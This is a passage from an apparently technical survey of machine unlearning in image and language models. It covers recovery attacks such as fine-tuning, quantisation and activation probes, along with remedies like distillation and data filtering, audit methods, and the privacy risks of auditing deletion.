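Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested four unlearning methods on Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator. Two were versions of ESD, the 2023 method that reverses a prompt's effect on the picture: ESD-X changes only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-U changes the others. The third, UCE, is the exact edit to cross-attention described earlier, and the fourth, Receler, adds small modules. The targets were Van Gogh's style and golf balls. After unlearning,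 the researchers trained each model on pictures of other subjects, from those closest to the target to the most distant. They counted the target as returned when a classifier found it in at least 30% of pictures and a second measure gave the same result. They repeated the test after a hardening step. The checkpoints are numbered 0 to 9.

| Operator and target | Pictures showing the target after unlearning | Checkpoint at which it returned | The same, after hardening |
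|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-U, Van Gogh | about 5% | 6 | never |
| ESD-U, golf ball | about 5% | 1 | 4 |
| ESD-X, Van Gogh | about 5% | never | never |
| ESD-X, golf ball | about 5% | 4 | 4 |
| UCE, Van Gogh | 11% | never | never |
| UCE, golf ball | 80% | unlearning had failed | unlearning had failed |
| Receler, Van Gogh | 0% | never | never |
| Receler, golf ball | about 5% | never | never |

The target returned in three of the seven cases where unlearning had worked at first, fewer than the paper's opening claim that current methods share this weakness would suggest. "Never" also overstates UCE's success with Van Gogh's style, which rose from 11% to 24% of the edited model's pictures and stayed just under the cut-off. Aladawi and colleagues think ESD-U did worse than ESD-X because later training changes the same weights that ESD-U had changed. The golf ball may have returned early partly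 because the training pictures at that stage showed the most closely related subjects.

Hardening continues the unlearning for a while but blocks changes in directions that matter for chosen neighbouring concepts. It delayed the golf ball's return to checkpoint 4 when the neighbours were objects that look like golf balls, such as pearls and eggs, but only to checkpoint 2 when they were other sports balls. For Van Gogh's style under ESD-U, it lowered the peak from 71.4% to 28.6%, which barely passes. Aladawi and colleagues say the method guarantees that later training can't undo the erasure, but their own golf-ball results contradict this. It's also hard to see how the guarantee could hold, since the method restricts only the provider's hardening steps, and someone who downloads the model can train it without the restriction.

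Training an erased model on the target style is a harsher test. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) applied it to six erased versions of Stable Diffusion. The paper's own method, CeFlune, initially kept Van Gogh's style out of 99% of pictures, but this fell to 6.5% halfway through training and to zero by the end. AdvUnlearn started at 92% and finished at 72.5%, while the other four methods finished between 1.5% and 18.5%. The experiment froze each erased model and trained only a small added module. People routinely use such modules to teach a generator new styles, so the result doesn't show whether the training recovered Van Gogh's style or taught it afresh. Repeating the test on a generator that had not been trained on his paintings would distinguish the two. The paper also notes that quick restoration may be useful to a provider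 that no longer needs to erase a concept.

Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, found that restoring Van Gogh's style to a model erased with ESD was essentially as easy as training the ordinary model, which still had the style, on his work. Their defence, which scrambles the model's internal response to the target while training it to keep safe content, kept the style from returning for about six times as long. After that, the model could produce pictures resembling the training examples but could not apply the style to a new subject, such as a cat. With an earlier defence, the model produced pure noise instead, but that defence damaged unrelated pictures much more.

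### Rounding the weights

Providers often quantise a model, which means storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues showed that this can bring back content that a model seemed to have lost. A weight stored in four bits can take only 16 values, so rounding can erase the small changes made by unlearning. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.51 to 0.53, both round to 0.5. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that more than 80% of the knowledge returned in some settings, and explains that rounding cancels changes smaller than half the distance between permitted values. This is a rule of thumb. Most changes that small are lost, but a change from 0.54 to 0.56 survives because the two values round differently.

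Rounding a model's weights adds no information about the target, so a specific fact that comes back was almost certainly still in the weights. This makes the test easier to interpret than one that trains the model further. Rounding can also bring content back by accident. A company could have an auditor check its model at full precision and then serve a compressed copy that gives out Hanna Brook's address.

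Several newer unlearning methods still work after the model's weights are rounded to lower precision. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery at eight or four bits, although four-bit models lost some general ability. JensUn's worst-case accuracy on forget questions stayed at zero in both formats. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for weight settings where small changes do little to restore the target content. Its method is much more robust on MUSE and achieves this by perturbing only about 0.1% of the weights.

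*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports low memorisation after four-bit rounding on both halves of MUSE, but its results are more mixed than that. The model's score for knowledge of the forget set fell by 5.4 points to 25.5 on the books but rose by 9.4 points to 28.8 on the news articles, an increase of almost half.

Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. *QUAIL*'s remedy trains the model until the change in its outputs is large enough to survive rounding. This may be what a provider needs before compressing a model, but even with a larger change in outputs, the content may still be suppressed rather than removed.

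### Reading the activations

A tester with white-box access can also search a model's activations for the target content. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) attached a small decoder to each layer of unlearned models. Each decoder started as a copy of the model's own output layer. The researchers trained it to turn the activations at its layer into text, then tested it on forget examples held out of its training. Across TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, the decoders recovered content that the models no longer produced. The paper concludes that unlearning had mainly made the final output step insensitive to the information. It adds that a model can fail every multiple-choice question while a decoder can still write out the answer from its activations.

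Holding out some examples prevents the decoder from memorising the answers it is later tested on. But TOFU's answers are partly guessable, so the decoder could still get some right without recovering removed content. Running the same decoder on a reference model retrained without that content would show how much of its success comes from guessing.

Other probes avoid training a decoder. A simple one, the logit lens, applies the model's output layer directly to the activations of an earlier layer. In *Beyond Forgetting*, it failed to find the missing knowledge in models that later regained nearly all their original accuracy with further training. Unlearning had probably changed the form of the activations, so the output layer no longer fitted them. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) tries to correct for this with a Jacobian lens, which estimates how the remaining layers would transform an activation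 before translating it into words. For Hanna Brook, the tester could check how highly "Mill" ranks among the candidate words at each layer, even if the model finally answers "I don't know".

Such traces matter only if someone can use them. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) found that the amount of information remaining in activations correlates with how vulnerable the model is to known reconstruction attacks. The paper suggests using this amount as a risk score, so that a system declines to answer when the score is high. This adds another layer of suppression but leaves the information in the model.

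### Suppression as the usual outcome

Ren and colleagues conclude from the evidence available in mid-2025 that many unlearning methods meant to remove knowledge in practice suppress it. They concentrate on gradient ascent and its variants. In one study they discuss, researchers compared a model's activations for TOFU questions about authors it had unlearned, authors it had kept, and authors it had never seen. The activations for kept and unseen authors stayed close together, while those for unlearned authors formed a distant cluster. If the model had lost its knowledge of the unlearned authors, its activations for them should have resembled those for the unseen authors. The separation tended to be clearer when suppression was better.

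Ren and colleagues also added an unlearned question to a prompt containing an ordinary one, and the model became worse at answering the ordinary question. They infer that the forget data had become a cue for the model to appear ignorant. This fits the training objective, which rewards errors whenever the forget text appears but includes nothing to identify or delete the underlying knowledge.

The newer results support this reading for many operators, but not for all. Receler, JensUn and KUDA each withstood at least one test that other operators failed. They may have removed more of the content, or they may suppress it in a way that those tests don't undo.

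### Distilling into a fresh model

Lee and colleagues' experiment with English and Korean also suggests a remedy. Because the problem lies in the old weights, a provider can unlearn the target in the usual way, then train a new model with random starting weights to imitate the unlearned one. Training by imitation, called distillation, is already commonly used to make smaller and cheaper models. The new model inherits none of the old weights, and the outputs it copies contain little of the target.

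In the language and arithmetic tests, models distilled after unlearning relearned the target much more slowly than models that had only been unlearned, and sometimes almost as slowly as models trained on filtered data. The distilled model's robustness depends on how well the initial unlearning worked. In the arithmetic test, RMU left 6.8% accuracy on the target and only 62% on the skills to keep, compared with 1.3% and 80% for a method that makes the model's answers as uncertain as possible. The distilled version of the RMU model was correspondingly less robust.

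Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so the group also tried damaging the old one. Their method, UNDO, computes

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

where θ_suppressed denotes the unlearned weights, N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α runs from 0 (the old weights) towards 1 (nothing but noise). The damaged model then learns to imitate the unlearned one. More damage gives more resistance and takes more computation to repair. The researchers measure resistance as

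(P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

where each P is performance on the target after relearning. If the unlearned model regains 60% accuracy, the one trained on filtered data 20%, and the distilled one 28%, the result is 0.8, or four fifths of the way to the filtered model. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched training from scratch on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the computation, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

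Those tests used tiny models in which the target made up a large, clearly separate part of the training. On WMDP, with a two-billion-weight Gemma model, UNDO again slowed relearning but reduced general knowledge scores by almost five points on average. Other methods made a similar trade-off between slower relearning and general knowledge. Lee and colleagues blame the drop on too little training after the damage, since they used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original training corpus. That explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet shown on a large commercial model that more training would prevent the drop.

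### Never training on the content

O'Brien and colleagues tested keeping hazardous content out of the training data as an alternative to unlearning. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. Filtering took less than 1% of the total training computation and caused no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

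The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. According to O'Brien and colleagues, this is more than ten times what existing defences added after training could withstand. One of those defences, circuit breaking, reroutes the activations that harmful text produces. In ordinary questioning it performed about as well as filtering, and slightly better on multiple-choice questions. The difference became clear only with further training. Circuit breaking quickly failed when the researchers trained the model on general text unrelated to biology, while the filtered models' scores didn't change.

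Filtering does not stop a model from using content supplied in the prompt, the weakness of removal discussed earlier. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and supplied a passage containing each answer. The filtered models answered well but models with circuit breaking did not, so the two defences complement each other. No model withstood further training combined with a supplied passage. The danger is smaller if the person already has the passage, because the model then adds less to what they could read themselves. A hosted service can even benefit from a model's ability to use such passages, because the provider could give only trusted users access to a restricted library.

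Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for habits. Two other groups removed toxic text from training data in 2025, and their models sometimes became easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or obey a bad request. This hypothesis fits both sets of results.

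Their models were modest, with about 50% accuracy on WMDP's biology questions before filtering, and the tests measured textbook-style knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack. Filtering also has to come before training, so it suits content that a provider can foresee wanting to exclude, such as instructions for modifying a virus. The provider would have to retrain the model to filter out content after a request it couldn't foresee, such as Hanna Brook's.

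### When recovery fails

A successful recovery test with a proper control is strong evidence that unlearning left something behind, but a failed test shows only that one method, with a given amount of data and computation, did not restore the target. O'Brien and colleagues describe their attacks as giving a lower bound on the worst case. The logit lens results show why this caution is needed, since a tester who had used only that probe would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

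A failure to recover removed content is more informative when the tests are varied and strong enough to succeed on other models. If a procedure restores the content in a model known to suppress it but fails on the model under examination, the tester at least knows that the procedure can work. If the examined model also relearns the content no faster than a control model that was never exposed to it, the provider has reasonable evidence of removal. Several researchers have argued that resistance to many forms of tampering could support a formal safety argument that a model lacks a capability.

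Resistance to further training matters most for published weights, because the developer can't recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps is not many in absolute terms, because a person able to run 100 could usually run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training material to be the greater obstacle. WMDP's data and questions cost over $200,000 to produce, even though they cover only harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

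Customers of a hosted chatbot normally can't train or round its weights, so its provider may be able to accept a model that would fail a recovery test. Shankar and colleagues warn that most published evaluations assume such limited access and therefore understate the threat in many real deployments. The provider can also accidentally restore Hanna Brook's address by training the chatbot further or compressing it.

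## Experiments that compare the model before and after unlearning

Besides the finished model, a provider can give an auditor the model as it was before unlearning, or rerun its training and unlearning procedures on data the auditor chooses. The auditor can then look for traces of the deletion itself. In Hanna Brook's case, the auditor could check whether the probability of her address fell much further than the probability of the choir's concert dates. A large difference would be evidence that the company did something to the address, but would not prove that the address is gone.

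### Guessing what the model once learned

Sarmasarkar and colleagues audit the procedure rather than any particular model. Their auditor sets aside a pool of candidate data, divides it into batches and repeats the following steps many times:

1. The auditor picks half of the batches at random.
2. The provider trains a model on those batches and the retain set. The other half of the pool stays unused.
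3. The provider unlearns the picked batches.
4. The auditor examines the unlearned model and guesses which batches the provider had used.

If unlearning were perfect, the model would contain nothing to distinguish an unlearned batch from one it was never trained on, so the auditor would be right half the time when trying to tell them apart.

To guess better than that, the auditor first practises on 50 runs where the picked batches are known. For each example, the auditor records the probability p that the unlearned model gives to the right answer and converts it to ln(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out values near 0 and 1. The converted values form two bell curves, one for runs that used the example and one for runs that didn't. In a scored run, the auditor checks which curve better fits each example's new value, adds up the evidence from the examples in each batch, and may skip batches with weak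 evidence.

The number of correct guesses then gives a lower bound on ε, which caps how far the results of unlearning may differ from those of a procedure that never used the forget set. Suppose there are six batches, so that the auditor can pick three of them in 20 ways. Under a certificate with parameter ε (and δ = 0), each of the 20 resulting distributions of models lies within a factor e^ε of the same reference, and therefore within e^(2ε) of the others. It follows that the chance of guessing the whole selection correctly is at most

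e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + 19)

The chance of guessing the whole selection correctly in one run is 5% when ε is 0, 28% when ε is 1 and 74% when ε is 2. An auditor would guess it correctly in all ten runs only about 5% of the time at ε = 2, and less often at any smaller value. An auditor who does so can therefore reject any claim of ε below 2 with 95% confidence. For partly correct guesses, the calculation also counts how many possible selections would match the guess in a given number of places.

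### Certified and heuristic methods

Sarmasarkar and colleagues tried this on a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, which contains 100 classes of pictures, and on a small model that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays. They tested four heuristic methods, which have no valid proof in these settings, and two certified ones. On CIFAR-100, they chose the candidate pictures either at random or mostly from different classes than the retained pictures. The table shows the lower bounds on ε, with ranges covering different settings of the same method.

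| Method | CIFAR-100, random split | CIFAR-100, separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent, then training on the retain set | 79.5 | 86 | 0.2 |
| Alternating ascent and ordinary training | 96–101 | 0–66 | 0.2–14.4 |
| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |
| Model clipping (certified) | about 0 | about 0 | not tested |
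| Rewind-to-delete (certified) | small | small | not tested |

The study's summary that heuristic methods frequently exceed 50–60 holds only for images. On the Shakespeare text, no bound exceeded 16.1 and gradient ascent was almost undetectable, though this doesn't necessarily mean that gradient ascent works better on text.

The Hessian-based update best shows why such audits are needed. It uses the curvature of the error surface to estimate where training without the forget set would have ended, moves the weights there and adds noise. Its proven guarantee holds only for convex losses, a condition that a provider quoting the proof could easily overlook. On this neural network, the method had the highest bound of all. Adding ten times as much noise lowered the bound from 142.5 to 0.2, but also lowered the classifier's accuracy on new pictures from 51% to 19%.

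In the picture tests, each batch was a single image, and the auditor guessed on 3,000 of the 4,500 candidates. By the study's formula, a bound of about 80 corresponds to roughly 66% correct guesses, and 142.5 to roughly 71%. Although a bound of 80 represents an enormous ratio, e^80, 66% means odds of only about two to one for a typical image. The bounds are so large because certified unlearning has to hold for the whole forget set at once, and weak evidence about thousands of images adds up. Some images were much more exposed than others. On the 100 images about which the auditor was most confident, gradient ascent's bound of 17.5 implies about 89% correct guesses.

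The contrast between certified and heuristic methods is less clear than it looks in the table, because the two groups were tested differently. For certified methods, the auditor used six batches of 750 images. Even if the auditor had guessed every batch correctly in all 100 scored runs, the formula could not have given a bound above about 3.2. In the image tests of heuristic methods, the highest possible bound was above 1,000. Batch size alone makes a large difference. Gradient ascent scored up to 90 with single images but at most 1.3 with batches of 500.

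Sarmasarkar and colleagues chose larger batches for certified methods because the added noise hides the effect of a single image, and an auditor guessing thousands of barely detectable effects does no better than chance. Using larger batches is a sensible way to look for a faint signal. But a fair comparison would also need the heuristic methods' results on the same six batches, so the size of the gap in the table means little.

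There are other reasons for caution about the certified results. The proof for rewind-to-delete requires full-batch training, and the classifier trained in this way was right about 4% of the time on 100 classes, so it had little to forget. Model clipping gave a bound of about zero even when its certificate allowed ε to be 100,000, a value that promises nothing. Either the noise hid far more than the proof requires or the auditor was too weak to notice what remained. (Two of the study's three researchers also helped to design model clipping.)

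The group used simple convex problems to find out how much such an auditor misses. In a linear regression task, a related auditor found a lower bound on ε of 1.45 when the certified upper bound was 5, and 4.43 when it was 20. A provider therefore can't treat a low bound as an estimate of ε.

All the neural-network bounds also assume that δ is zero. With thousands of single-image batches, allowing even a δ of one in ten billion would leave the test unable to reject anything. A provider that claims a small positive δ could object that the high bounds do not refute its claim.

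### What the repeated runs would cost

Auditing each heuristic method took 50 practice runs and ten scored runs. One run of training and unlearning took 45 to 60 minutes on a single graphics card, so the 60 runs took two to three days of computing. The version for certified methods needs more runs because the auditor practises separately on every possible selection. With 20 selections, 50 practice runs for each and 100 scored runs, the total is 1,100 runs.

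The Shakespeare model has about 825,000 weights, roughly a ten-thousandth as many as an eight-billion-weight Llama model. No provider will retrain a commercial model 60 times for a deletion request. IBM says that retraining one takes months and costs millions of dollars. If each run cost at least $2 million and took three months, 60 runs would cost at least $120 million and take 15 years when run one after another.

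An audit could use less compute by adding the candidate batches only in a short final round of training, as TOFU does with its invented authors, and repeating only that round. The result would apply to data learned late in training, but Hanna Brook's pages may have appeared at any point. A provider could also audit the procedure on a much smaller model, but would have to argue that the result also applies to the full-size model.

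Even a full audit would cover only 60 test models, none of which is the public chatbot. As with a certificate, Hanna Brook would need separate evidence that the company applied the same procedure to that chatbot.

### Measuring the change in the output

An auditor who has both the old and the new model can compare them without repeated training, as in TAPE, which Wang and colleagues published in 2025. According to Sarmasarkar and colleagues, TAPE trains a reconstructor on the difference between the two models' outputs. Unlearning an example should leave a trace of it in that difference. If the company had returned the old model unchanged, there would be no difference. But a company that only lowers the probability of an address also changes the output, so a trace of the address is evidence that the company intervened, but not that it removed the address completely.

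Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, use a simpler measure. They take the correct answer to a question and compare the probabilities that the two models give to its tokens:

G = average over the answer's tokens of [ln p_old − ln p_new]

Suppose the old model gave Hanna Brook's address a probability of 60% and the new one gives it 1%. If the address is a single token, G is ln 60, or about 4.1. If the probability of a concert date fell from 50% to 48%, G is only 0.04.

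To summarise many such gaps, Tiwary and colleagues use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here, it is the probability that a randomly chosen example from the forget set has a larger gap than a randomly chosen one from the retain set, with ties counting as half. If three forget examples have gaps of 4.1, 2.0 and 0.3, and three retained ones have gaps of 0.5, 0.1 and 0, the forget example has the larger gap in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. A value of 0.5 means that the gaps don't distinguish the two sets, and 1 means that a single cut-off separates them perfectly.

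Tiwary and colleagues call this separation "auditability" and treat it as evidence that a provider can offer to someone who has requested deletion. But the provider computes it, so the person has to trust both the calculation and the choice of models. The published figures are also somewhat inflated, because for each operator the researchers reported whichever of four statistics separated the groups best. For gradient ascent with a retain term, for example, three of the statistics gave an AUROC of 1.0 and the fourth gave 0.0, which means it separated the groups perfectly but in the wrong direction.

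A more basic problem is that the gap is unreliable evidence of removal. A model retrained without the three pages might infer the address from the retain set and give it about as often as the old model did. The gap would then be close to zero, even though the pages no longer influenced the model. An operator could also produce a large gap by training the model to refuse the question while leaving the address in the weights.

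### Four criteria that conflict

The researchers compared eleven unlearning operators on four criteria: forgetting, retention, leakage and auditability. They measured forgetting by how many of the correct answer's informative words were missing from the model's reply, and retention by how many such words remained in replies about retained material. Leakage was whether an outsider who sees only the replies can tell that a question concerns deleted data. To simulate this outsider, they checked the replies for refusals and repetitive text, and compared them with replies to similar questions about authors who were not in the model's training data.

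The table gives their verdicts for a model that had to forget a tenth of TOFU's invented authors.

| Operators | Auditable | Little leakage | Forgets | Retains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, PDU, UNDIAL | yes | yes | yes | no |
| RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, weighted gradient ascent | yes | no | yes | no |
| DPO | yes | no | yes | yes |
| SimNPO | yes | partly | partly | no |
| CEU | no | yes | no | no |
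| Plain gradient ascent, SatImp | no | partly | no | no |

No operator met all four criteria. Auditability and low leakage conflict, because an operator that greatly changes how the model treats deleted data may also make its replies look odd. DPO, used here to train the model to answer "I don't know", is an example. The model kept most of its other knowledge, but its refusals revealed which questions it had been trained to avoid. The refusals were easier to recognise in larger models, with the outsider's AUROC on a simple test for refusals rising from 0.61 at one billion weights to 0.88 at eight billion.

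Tiwary and colleagues attribute the unauditable cases to operators that never directly constrain the probability of the forget answers. That can't explain plain gradient ascent, which only lowers this probability. A likelier explanation is that ascent also damaged the answers the model was supposed to keep. Afterwards, the three-billion-weight model reproduced only 40% of the informative words in those answers, so the gap had probably widened for both groups.

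Whether a method meets all four criteria also depends on how much the model has to forget. When the same model had to forget 1% of the authors instead of 10%, SatImp scored 0.97 for forgetting, 0.86 for retention, 0.95 for leakage (where 1 is best) and 1.00 for auditability. By the cut-offs implied in the table, it narrowly failed on leakage. So the conflict between the criteria looks severe for large deletions and may be manageable for small ones. The study did not test a single person's request, which would be smaller still.

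### A passed audit with the original weights in service

Tiwary and colleagues propose a remedy that can be applied after any of the eleven operators. Its first part, GapWiden, trains the unlearned model further so that G reaches at least 6 on the forget set and stays near zero on the retain set. At a gap of 6, each token of the answer is about 400 times less likely, on average, under the new model than under the old one. If the old model gave Hanna Brook's address a 60% chance, the new one would give it 0.15%.

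This training optimises the same quantity that the audit measures. On TOFU, it raised the three operators with poor scores to an AUROC of almost 1. But a test loses much of its value once a provider trains directly on it. A large gap after GapWiden shows that the provider successfully trained for one, whereas before GapWiden it was at least a side effect of an attempt to remove something.

GapWiden also made deleted data easier for outsiders to spot, so the second part, GapVeil, changes how the system answers. The original model drafts a reply to each question, and the system uses both models to calculate the gap, G, for that draft. If the gap is below a threshold, the user receives the draft. Otherwise, the system rejects it, bans its informative words and asks the original model for another. It repeats this up to three times. If every draft fails, the user receives the one with the smallest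 gap.

Suppose someone asks where Hanna Brook lives. The original model drafts "14 Mill Lane". The unlearned model gives this answer a very low probability, so the gap between the two models is large and the system rejects the draft. The system then bans "14", "Mill" and "Lane", and the original model writes another draft. This one might contain an invented address, or it might say "the corner house near the church". If the unlearned model doesn't give that description a low probability, the system will send it.

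Users therefore see only the original model's replies, and the unlearned model serves only as a detector. GapVeil is in effect an output filter, and it removes nothing from the weights that generate the replies. The audit still shows near-perfect separation because it compares the original weights with those of the unlearned model, which is never used to generate replies.

This also explains the remedy's best result, a rise in average retention from 0.63 to 0.96 when the eight-billion-weight model had to forget a tenth of the authors. The original model was never damaged, so it still answers retained questions well. Forgetting improved only slightly, from 0.90 to 0.93. On MUSE's news articles, where the material to forget overlaps heavily with the material to keep, the filter rejected too many legitimate answers and retention fell from 0.57 to 0.38.

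The published sample replies show that the remedy can also make the model give false answers. When asked whether an invented geologist holds a teaching post, the original model correctly answers that she teaches at the University of Karachi, but with the remedy it confidently answers that she has no tie to any educational institution. When asked which awards an author has won, the model treated with DPO alone replies "I'm not sure I can answer that", but with the remedy it names an award that he never received. These errors harm nobody in a benchmark of fictitious authors. But a chatbot that replaced Hanna Brook's address with an invented one could send a stranger to somebody else's door, so "I don't know" would be a better reply.

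Tiwary and colleagues are open about using the original model to draft answers. They argue that GapWiden records the deletion in the parameters while GapVeil hides its visible effects. That is accurate for the second model's parameters, but misleading if a provider presents it as evidence about the deployed system. Someone who asked the provider to stop using her data could reasonably object, because the provider still uses the model trained on it for every conversation.

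The audit creates part of the problem, because calculating the before-and-after gap requires the original model. The provider can't repeat the audit if it deletes the old weights, but it still holds the address if it keeps them. It could serve the unlearned model and keep the original offline for checks, but it would lose the gains in retention that make the remedy attractive. Auditors also need to find out which model writes the replies, because G doesn't show this.

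### Comparing internal states

A provider can make a system's outputs pass an audit without changing the model's internal state. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* therefore compares the model's internal representations before and after unlearning. Its method, Representation Unlearning Verification (RUV), needs grey-box access to both versions, which means the auditor runs them in software that exposes their activations but not their weights. The auditor tests both on the forget examples and uses an equal number of retained examples as controls.

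RUV takes four measurements for each example:

- how far the set of strongly active units has changed
- how far the whole list of activations has changed direction
- how many of the example's nearest neighbours, among a fixed set of reference pictures, have been replaced
- how much less closely the example resembles reference pictures of a suitable class

For the third, suppose a photograph's five nearest neighbours in the old model and its five in the new one share two pictures. The two lists contain eight different pictures, so the score is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75. Identical lists would score zero.

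Ordinary retraining also changes activations, so RUV subtracts the average change in the controls from the average change in the forget examples. It then shuffles the labels "forget" and "control" many times to see how large a difference arises by chance. The auditor accepts the claim of unlearning only if at least two of the four effects exceed a limit set by this shuffling.

Across three image datasets and several unlearning methods, RUV was right in 98.9% of cases when the request covered a whole class or identity, and in 94.9% when it covered selected examples. These figures come from image classifiers. Language models can store facts in ways that depend on how a question is worded, and the study's main results don't cover this.

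The main tests on selected examples removed a tenth of the training pictures, far more than the three pages that concern Hanna Brook. With three forget examples and three controls, the labels can be assigned in only 20 ways. The most favourable arrangement would arise by chance one time in 20, so the shuffling test could hardly provide convincing evidence for a request this small.

RUV's accuracy measures how well it recognises that an unlearning method has acted on the model. The tested methods include approximate ones such as SCRUB, which alternates between raising the error on the forget set and repairing the model on the retain set. Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited a method of this kind and obtained bounds around 100 on randomly split pictures. The two audits could therefore reach opposite verdicts on similar models and both be correct, because the activations may have moved substantially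 while still carrying traces of the forgotten pictures.

RMU, which works by misdirecting activations, raises the same doubt for language models. An audit of internal change would probably find a large shift, even though further training can restore much of the knowledge. RUV is better suited to catching a provider that has left its model's internals unchanged than to showing that removal is complete. It also assumes that the software reports activations accurately, and other methods are needed for attestation, the evidence that the audited model is the one serving users.

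### How an audit can reveal who asked for deletion

Evidence that a model has unlearned someone's data is also evidence that the data was in the training set and that somebody wanted it removed. This might be a minor embarrassment for Hanna Brook, but it could reveal the diagnosis of a patient whose records came from a clinic's files.

The risk of exposing deleted data is greatest when an outsider can query the model before and after the change. Tiwary and colleagues cite attacks from 2021 and 2022 that compare two versions of a model to identify or reconstruct deleted data. These attacks exploit the same difference that the audit measures. Later attacks compare the weights, which can disclose more. If a developer publishes a model's weights before and after unlearning one person's records, anyone who downloaded both sets can look for what changed. Combining many deletion requests in one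 update should make it harder to link a change to a particular person, but it delays each deletion.

An outsider who has only the model after unlearning may still notice that something was removed. If a chatbot answers questions about every member of a choir except one, the omission draws attention to her. Researchers call this the Streisand effect, after Barbra Streisand, whose attempt to suppress a photograph of her house made the photograph famous.

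GapVeil reduces this leakage but doesn't eliminate it. Tiwary and colleagues measure an attacker's advantage as the distance of the AUROC from 0.5. Across the eleven operators, this advantage ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 without GapVeil and from 0.11 to 0.15 with it, so the worst operators improved greatly while the best didn't improve at all. An attacker with an advantage of 0.15 can still rank 65 pairs in 100 correctly. The main results give most operators a leakage score at or near the ideal value of 1, but only because the scoring formula treats every AUROC below 0.5 as harmless. An attacker who notices that deleted data produces unusually normal replies can reverse the rule, as the researchers point out when they explain the advantage measure.

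The audits differ in how much they expose the person who made the request. To calculate G or run RUV, the auditor needs the deleted examples themselves, so Hanna Brook's three pages would have to go to another organisation before anyone could confirm their removal. The provider could do the calculation internally and publish only a summary, but then outsiders would have to trust it. In Sarmasarkar and colleagues' design, the auditor chooses the candidate data, which could be about invented people or come from volunteers, so the test does not need to include any real request. However, the design requires repeated training, and it tests the company's procedure rather than whether Brook's address was removed.

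## Evidence arranged in advance: markers, records and cryptographic proofs

Preparation before training can make a later deletion much easier to check. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) explain in *Governing AI Forgetting* that a provider's word may not be enough, because users can't see whether a model has unlearned their data, and the provider has a reason to skip unlearning, since it tends to make the model less accurate. To prepare, users can plant something recognisable in their data, and providers can keep records or produce proofs.

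### Planted markers

Suppose a user of a photo service stamps a small pattern on some of her pictures and labels them all "heron", whatever they show. A classifier trained on them may learn to label any picture with the pattern "heron". If she later asks the service to delete her pictures, she can submit new ones with the pattern and count how often they are still labelled "heron". Sommer and colleagues turned this idea into a statistical test, Athena, in 2022.

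The test compares two hypotheses. If the service has deleted her pictures, the model gives the planted answer only at some chance rate q. If it has not, the model gives it at a higher rate p. With n test pictures, the probability of at least k planted answers after an honest deletion is

Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) · q^j · (1 − q)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j pictures out of n. Take a classifier with ten labels, so that q is about 10%, and 20 test pictures. A user who complains when she sees five or more herons wrongly accuses an honest service 4.3% of the time. If the marker works half the time while her data is still in the model, she misses a failed deletion only 0.6% of the time. But if it works only 20% of the time, she misses 63% of failed deletions.

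A false accusation becomes more likely when many people test. Lin and colleagues model an auditor who runs several independent tests and declares a violation if any fails. With ten tests, each with a 4.3% chance of a false accusation, an honest service would fail about 36% of audits. Requiring seven herons instead of five lowers the share of failed audits to 2.4%, but each test then misses 5.8% of failed deletions even with the stronger marker.

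Hanna Brook can't use this test, because nobody planted a marker in the three pages before the company collected them. Even if the choir had added a nonsense phrase to its newsletter, a model might not have learned it from one page in an enormous training set. The test would also check for the phrase rather than her address, and the model could lose one and keep the other.

### Shards and saved checkpoints

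Bourtoule and colleagues' sharding scheme, SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated), relies instead on the provider's preparation. The provider splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers. It also divides each shard into slices, adds them to the training one at a time, and saves a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) before each new slice. To delete a page, the provider returns to the checkpoint saved just before that page's slice was added and retrains only that shard's model from there, without the page.

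Suppose there are 20 shards of ten slices, and every slice takes equally long to train. Deleting a randomly placed page requires retraining an average of 5.5 of the 200 slices, or 2.75% of the original computation. If Hanna Brook's three pages are in three different shards, the average rises to about 8%. The advantage over full retraining shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. With 100 randomly placed deletions, each shard has only a 0.6% chance of containing none of the deleted pages, so the provider has to retrain nearly all of the models, many from an early slice.

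This helps an auditor because a deletion becomes a definite event with a short record: the shard, the checkpoint, the remaining data and the new weights. The auditor can repeat only that part of the training. *zkUnlearner* points out that a cryptographic proof could likewise cover only the affected shard's model.

The scheme requires the provider to store every checkpoint, and the old ones still carry the deleted page's influence. A language model trained on a twentieth of the text would probably be much weaker than one trained on all of it, and combining 20 weak models may not make up the difference. Thudi and colleagues showed that a provider can write a plausible training log for data it didn't use, so a record of the retraining is only as reliable as the assurance that the retraining took place.

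### Proving that the computation ran

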